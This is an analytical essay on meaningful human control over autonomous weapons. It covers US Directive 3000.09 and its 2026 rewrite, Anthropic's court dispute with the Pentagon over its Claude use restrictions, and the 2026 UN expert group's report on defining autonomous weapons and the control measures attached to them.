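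On this account, developers can supply much of the control. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx. He quotes another lawyer's argument that even in fully autonomous mode, the gun's targeting reflects the judgement of the engineers who studied the data and wrote programs to recognise a threat. He compares their work to bringing up a child. If a father is walking towards a busy road with his four-year-old and a neighbour's, he can trust his own child to stop at the end of the path because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand.

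The comparison works because the father taught his daughter about roads and is now taking her to one, just as C-RAM's engineers prepared it for rockets and mortar shells flying at a base. DiNapoli's exchange between stages fails when the developer cannot have the relevant information. Testing could not have revealed the hospital that later opened beside the radar. Someone has to find that out at the time, however much control people exercised earlier.

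DiNapoli argues that people control an AI system only if its developers understand how it produces its results. He imagines an analyst who words her request for ten priority targets with great care. If the developers don't understand how the system produces the list, because its design is opaque or they tested it too little, her control is an illusion. But he does not think they need to trace every step inside it. Kepler understood how the planets move from long observation, decades before Newton explained why, and extensive testing can give people the same kind of knowledge of an AI system. This supports using a trained image recogniser whose parameters nobody can interpret, although the analogy with planets is weaker in war because an enemy may change his behaviour to deceive the system, for example by disguising his trucks.

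He also shows how control at different stages affects who answers for a mistake. Suppose a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat within a small area, and it kills a civilian:

- If several men there were wearing blue hats, the parameters were too broad, and the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff.
- If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its designers and testers.
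- If the drone could never tell blue from yellow and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with whoever trained the drone's operators.

People wrote the drone's software in all three cases, so that fact alone does not help to decide who was responsible.

DiNapoli's most practical criticism is that Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not the unarmed software that finds targets for them. In 2020 the US Army tested three such systems together, and the directive applies to none of them. TITAN gathers and enriches data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches each target with a weapon. An officer may still approve each strike, but only after software has decided which targets she sees. DiNapoli wants meaningful human control to apply to this whole process. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,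 likewise calls for treating the chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### A rewrite that is overdue

The directive did not change in 2025. The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

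On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required yearly reviews after that. As of early December there has been no public report of a new text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

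His questions matter because the directive is department policy, not a statute, so the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some senators want firmer rules. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon had meanwhile tried to set its own limit by contract.

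### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products.

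Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

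The government had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its information systems posed a national security risk. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the department's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum.

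On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the government.

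The appeals case was about procurement and the security of information systems. It did not involve an attack by an autonomous weapon or set a standard for human control over one. It is relevant because the government treated a developer's lasting influence over its software as a danger to the armed forces. Anthropic denied in its court filings that it could alter or shut off Claude once the military had deployed it.

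### When the developer and the commander want different things

Arguing that humans control a weapon by programming it does not settle which humans' control matters. A developer and a commander may want the same weapon to do different things.

Suppose a firm builds a drone that never strikes without an operator's confirmation. A commander sends it to attack a column of tanks in an empty valley, but the enemy jams the radio link and the drone flies home without striking. The firm's rule worked as intended, and the commander's lawful attack failed. If the same thing happened over a town full of refugees, most people would be glad of the rule. In both places the firm had more control over the drone than the commander did, and whether that was good depended on where the drone was.

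One reason to put the commander's control first is that international humanitarian law places duties of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. An engineer who wrote the software years earlier normally does neither. Under the directive, too, a weapon is judged by what commanders and operators intended. But a commander can plan around a developer's limit if she knows about it. A drone that needs a radio link is no less under her control than Wood's weapon with a range of five miles. She loses control if the limit is secret, or if the developer can change it after she has made her plans.

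The effect of a developer's limit on a commander's control therefore depends on how the developer imposes it. A contract term like Anthropic's restricts what the buyer may do with the software but does not by itself change how the software behaves. A rule built into the software does, but testers can find it and explain it to commanders. The most serious threat to a commander's control is a developer's continuing power to alter or withdraw the software, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did in testing. Running a fixed version on the army's own computers, with no outside access, would remove most of that threat.

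On this reasoning, the government's security argument is strongest against unannounced changes and weaker against a written term that it could read before signing. The government could reply that a contract term may also become a danger in wartime, because a firm that disagreed with the Pentagon's interpretation of words such as "lethal autonomous warfare" might withdraw its services in the middle of a campaign. Anthropic's supporters could answer that "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon free to relax its own safeguards, since the directive's requirements on human judgement are largely policy that the department can rewrite, while a contract term would have stayed in force.

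The June memorandum firmly favored the armed forces. It requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, materially modify, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for these systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. This wording is much closer to the language of control than that of the 2018 working paper, but its purpose is to secure the government's control against its suppliers. The memorandum does not specify how much control a commander must have over each attack.

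Keeping the developer out can also make a weapon harder to correct. Before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, the directive requires proof that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a truck recogniser starts flagging refugees' vehicles, the engineers who trained it are likely to know best which images it lacked and how to retrain it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, that someone must understand the weapon's effects and accept responsibility for them, is also easiest to meet when the developer stays involved. The Pentagon could let the firm propose corrections and test each one before installing it, although commanders would have to stop using the recogniser on the refugees' route in the meantime. It could instead retrain the recogniser itself, but it would need the data, the training methods and people who understood both.

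## The United Nations text of 2026: whether limits set in advance are enough

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces. States have been looking for common ground in the GGE, the CCW's group of experts in Geneva. On 28 May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held an online meeting on human control. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records the three questions he put to states (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems):

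1. Does compliance with IHL always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets?
2. Or can people sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts choosing targets by itself?
3. Which features of the context should determine how much control people need, and when?

Answering yes to the first question would rule out the sensor-fused shell and any Harpy that flies without a radio link. Few of the states that responded wanted a limit that strict.

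### What states answered in 2025

Germany, France, Australia and Brazil said that the law does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. It also said that because humans control the algorithms and the operations, human judgement enters through the chain of command. Germany's position is fairly close to McFarland's argument, although Germany relied on commanders as well as algorithms.

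France gave the fullest answer. It wanted people to exercise control and judgement both when they develop and program the weapon and when they define the framework for an operation, including the rules of engagement and mission parameters that limit time, area and objectives. It added that the operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where feasible.

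Russia listed similar limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with intervention, deactivation and realistic testing. But it wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. A state could then declare its developers' targeting rules sufficient, and nobody could show that it had broken a common standard.

The United States objected to the whole standard. It said that neither treaties nor customary law requires human control, and that controlling a weapon is only one way to comply with the law. It wanted the group to spell out the existing legal requirements and specific measures for meeting them.

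The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects, through a combination of bans and restrictions, rather than direct physical control at all times. Austria went further and said that people always need control, in the engagement phase as well as in development. It also said that indirect control differs from direct control in quality and does not have to come earlier. Military police who keep refugees off a supply road while a truck recogniser is running fit this description, because they affect what the weapon can hit during the attack without touching the weapon.

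Most of these answers accept limits set in advance, but "in advance" can mean an hour or ten years. France's two stages cover the developer and the commander. None of the states named above said the developer's stage would be enough by itself.

### How long before the attack

Human Rights Watch objected at the same meeting that the terms "direct" and "indirect" were unclear. It understood the chair's examples to be a switch for stopping the weapon and parameters set beforehand. It said that a switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it, and that parameters are less useful the earlier they are set. It argued that for control to be meaningful, people should exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before", because the user must judge, in quickly changing surroundings, whether a specific attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

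This is a strong argument against relying on the developer, because someone who finished a weapon's software in 2015 could not have weighed the harm to a hospital that opened in 2026. The argument is less clear about what a commander must do. If a loitering munition searches for nine hours before it strikes, the "time of attack" could mean the launch or the strike. If it means the launch, the commander's judgement may be nine hours old when the weapon strikes. If it means the strike, someone must decide at that moment, and Human Rights Watch is then asking for the direct control that Germany, France and Australia said the law does not always require.

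The ICRC's standard avoids some of this difficulty. In the last week of talks in 2026, it said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Under that standard, control depends on whether the facts behind a decision still hold. Six hours may be acceptable for a mine in deep water that civilians never enter, but ten minutes may be too long beside a road that families are using to flee.

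Ireland similarly suggested in 2025 that weapons might need less direct control on the open sea than in towns. Human Rights Watch distrusted this reasoning, warning that a weapon made for an empty place will probably spread or be misused. It argued that the level of control should decide where people may use a weapon, not the other way round. The Phalanx's move from ships to bases in Iraq partly supports the warning, although the US Army changed the ammunition and added precautions. The risk of spread is a good reason to regulate transfers and require a new review for each new setting, but it does not show that a crew lacks control of the gun on an empty sea.

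### What paragraph 25 includes

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists versions of the text from December 2025 and June 2026, draft reports from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report. Officially, the group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. But the chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

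Paragraph 25 of the report covers any set of weapons and technology that, working together, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. The international lawyer Sari quotes this opening sentence of the paragraph in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to the chair, a further sub-paragraph means that a weapon with this capability counts whenever someone uses it, even if the strike kills nobody.

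Before adoption, the chair put on record how the group had understood the paragraph, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Whether a system falls into the category depends on what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had declined to adopt proposals based on purpose or function. A loitering munition that can find and strike targets without a human in the loop therefore stays in the category, even if its manufacturer advertises one.

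The chair then specified that a weapon is still covered if people set a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently, meaning a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.

Norway had offered examples three days earlier, in a session that appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An enemy vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, in Norway's view, even if the operator has chosen each one. Applied to weapons discussed earlier, the distinction gives these results:

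| Weapon and task | What people chose | Covered by paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching a district for any hostile radar | A class | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A class, defined by speed and path | Yes |
| Truck recogniser guiding an unsupervised weapon along a road | A class | Yes |
| Homing missile fired at a tank column the crew has seen | A specific group | No |

The line is close to the one that Directive 3000.09 draws between choosing a type of target and selecting a specific group. It also means that a state cannot use the argument from programming to claim that its weapon isn't autonomous because people wrote the target profile. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had already said that a weapon stays in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

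Whether a weapon falls within the category of autonomous weapons does not show whether people control it well enough. The Phalanx does, and even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has accepted that it seems to be under meaningful human control. Weapons outside the category can also produce results that nobody wanted. In 1994, American pilots shot down two of their own side's Black Hawk helicopters after choosing the targets themselves. Austria made a related point in 2025, saying that a broad description of autonomous weapons would not mean prohibiting all of them.

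States also disagreed about whether choosing the target is enough to take a weapon out of the category. Suppose an operator picks out one army truck, and a drone finds it four hours later outside a school. Israel said that when people have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical targeting judgement. Norway, following Brazil, wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore replied that no state can do that. People can set parameters, but the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected, so a state can determine only the circumstances it expects. Singapore was objecting to the verb "determine", but its point applies to every limit set in advance. Such limits can narrow the ways the surroundings might affect the result, but they cannot settle that effect beforehand.

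Sari also finds a problem with how the paragraph applies to networks. One sensor may detect an object, a second system may validate it as a target, and a weapon elsewhere may strike it, while the next attack may use different components. A description based on what components can do together might then cover a sensor that nobody regards as part of a weapon, and perhaps subject it to a legal review. The developer also becomes harder to identify, because several firms may have written the rules that together pick the target.

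### "Human judgement and control" becomes "control and human judgment"

For more than a year, the drafts had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Brazil explained that the human control needed varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. Varella reports that Germany, Australia, Britain and the ICRC were among the phrase's supporters in 2025, and that Austria and Belgium accepted it but would have preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase.

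The United States complained, fairly, that states understood "control" and "judgement" differently. Australia counted design, testing and the setting of parameters as measures of control, and used "judgement" for a commander's decisions. South Africa took control to mean direct operation of the weapon, and judgement to mean the higher-level decision to authorise its use. A developer who finished work years before an attack can therefore have exercised control over the weapon in Australia's sense, but not in South Africa's.

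In the final week, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. The debate is in another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase was easy to read as requiring continuous human control over the weapon's operation. It said that people might exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the new word order because it saw human mechanisms as only one part of the controls needed. For instance, a drone's fuel tank limits where it can go, even if nobody acts during the flight.

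Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. In its comments on the chair's proposals, Human Rights Watch (2026) also strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both judgement and control. Under the new wording, a state could count a mechanism as control without showing that a particular person was exercising it. Britain answers that people must still judge the expected effects and choose mechanisms that give effect to that judgement. On this reading, the weapon's range limit is part of control only because a commander knows the range and relies on it.

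One proposed edit, apparently from Ireland, would have gone much further by requiring people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is a good one for the first burst from a Phalanx but a poor one for a munition that circles for hours, because its operators have time to act if they have a working link. Requiring this capacity where feasible, as France had suggested for deactivation in 2025, would have distinguished the two cases.

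By this stage there was wide agreement on the chair's original question. The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect, and exercised before or during an attack. The chair's proposed wording also mentioned both direct and indirect control. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural", and wanted people to judge the circumstances of the attack as well as the weapon's general legality.

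The chair presented the adopted report the following week. He said it included a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specified how people exercise them, and listed relevant measures. His account is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

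### The measures, one by one

The December draft contained five measures for ensuring control. States renumbered and reworded them several times before September, so the draft's wording differs from the adopted report's. The draft is still a useful guide to what each measure was meant to do and what states later disagreed about.

The first measure put the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human had to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, so a state could not hand the whole legal assessment to software. But the wording left open when the person had to make the assessment and whether it had to concern a specific attack. A lawyer who approved the weapon in 2015 could claim to have met the requirement, unless one read it together with the duty to verify each target and take precautions.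 Bangladesh wanted to close this gap.

The second measure required states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" could adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects. States would do this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This was where the draft departed furthest from the argument from programming, because the commander would have to foresee the weapon's effects and be able to limit them, even if the developer already understood the weapon.

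The ICRC noted in the final week that the list set no maximum area or duration. The chair had used the word "can" in some of the measures, and the ICRC took this to mean that users must be able to impose limits but need not impose every limit each time. It regarded all the measures as a minimum because they were already so general. Canada disagreed and said they were not cumulative obligations. If Canada was right, a state might limit the area and leave the weapon running for days.

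The chair's proposals had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted restored. The truck recogniser example shows why this limit matters. On the market road, a weapon that struck everything it flagged would hit about 20 civilian trucks in every thousand that passed. With the same area, duration and type of target but a limit of one engagement, it would hit one truck at most, with about a two-in-three chance that any truck it struck was civilian.

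The third measure prevented the weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Human Rights Watch described a later version as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and wanted to keep it. The measure would stop a drone that found no tanks in one town from extending its search to the next. However, a weapon with a fixed algorithm would satisfy the measure even if its target profile were bad. The Patriot software that misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile, for example, did not change any of its parameters.

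The fourth measure required that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. These options give people very different amounts of control. If medics put up tents beside a radar three hours into a Harpy's flight, a commander with a working link can call off the search. A timer that destroys the Harpy after nine hours protects people from a weapon left flying or lying on the ground, but it doesn't protect the medics if the Harpy finds the radar in the fourth hour.

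The last measure would have confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC wanted the narrower term from an earlier draft, "military objectives by nature". It argued that an object which is military only because of its purpose, use or location is more likely to have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. It had in mind targets such as an army lorry that carries shells on Monday and bread on Thursday. The narrower term would make a rule written years ago much safer, because fewer of the facts it relies on could change. It would not protect the hospital beside the radar, because the radar remains military by nature and a strike on it could still harm the hospital.

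The December draft backed these measures with a prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. A commander who sent a weapon into a district she knew nothing about could break this rule even if she had set a perimeter and a time limit. Peru said on 3 September that the revised draft still contained prohibitions in three paragraphs, and the chair mentioned prohibitions when he presented the final report.

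### What the last week weakened

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down". *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper *Público*, likewise says in its headline that the UN defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

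The clearest loss was the paragraph on the supply of weapons. The December draft said that states shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile regretted the deletion or expressed concern about it. The paragraph mattered for control because it applied before any commander had the weapon, so without it more depends on what people do at the time of use.

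Two other changes concern how well people must understand the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limits. The chair decided that understanding is hard to ensure, and now asks only that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, somebody likewise need only be in a position to understand the weapon, but that person must also accept responsibility for its effects. A commander who has the manual but never reads it could satisfy the chair's wording and still be badly mistaken about what her weapon will strike.

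Chile also complained, at a further session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the revised draft asked for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable but no longer explainable. Dropping explainability would help a developer whose image recogniser performs well in tests but has parameters nobody can interpret. If the tests cover the conditions of use, the loss of control may be small. The loss is larger after an accident, when investigators may be able to trace which software version ran and what images it received but not why it labelled a fire engine a rocket launcher.

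The earlier text was already qualified in December, when the words "States should ensure" introduced the five measures and "inter alia" marked them as examples. Norway, which had wanted more, called the September text a "razor-thin landing zone" and expected to have to "debug" it later, but thought it contained elements of value. Switzerland described it as the minimum needed to move forward.

### Turkey's statement on authorised parameters

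A few hours before the text was adopted, Turkey put its interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised in advance, including for self-protection and navigation. By then, 36D had most likely replaced the December measure against weapons changing their own parameters. Turkey added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase.

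Turkey's reading fits the December wording, which restricted changes to the parameters but allowed the weapon to act within them. The chair agreed to include Turkey's statement in the record. No other delegation responded before he suspended the session, but their silence does not show that the group shared Turkey's understanding.

Turkey used the word "previously" but did not say how recent the authorisation must be or who must give it. If a commander authorises an area and a target type an hour before launch, Turkey's position is close to Wood's case for control through limits on use. If a ministry authorises a target profile when it buys the weapon and nobody reviews it again, the position is close to the bare argument from programming. "Self-protection" is also broad. A drone could protect itself by turning away from a missile or by attacking the battery that fired it. If attacking the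 battery counts, the drone may strike an object its commander did not know about, in a place she has not checked.

### The Review Conference

The GGE's report is not binding. It recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and repeated that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

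Observers were not optimistic. Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, a preview of the conference, whether it would be another missed opportunity. A research paper for the German Bundestag, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), described a binding protocol as rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed one. Human Rights Watch, however, had counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

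The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and agreed on a mandate to write an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left its legal force undecided. A protocol would bind the states that join it, and other states could hold them to its wording on control. If the instrument becomes a political declaration, Russia could sign it and keep choosing its own forms of control without breaking a treaty. The drafters will also have to decide whether the measures are obligations or examples, which the ICRC and Canada disputed in the final week.

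The ICRC wants the text to include the two limits it proposed in August, a ban on targeting people and a restriction to military objectives by nature. Neither limit depends on anyone's judgement when the weapon is used. On 3 December, after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, again called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. That ban would answer much of the objection from dignity, because machines could no longer target soldiers like the one Orwell spared. It would still allow a Harpy to search a district for radars using an outdated map that shows the new hospital as a disused school.
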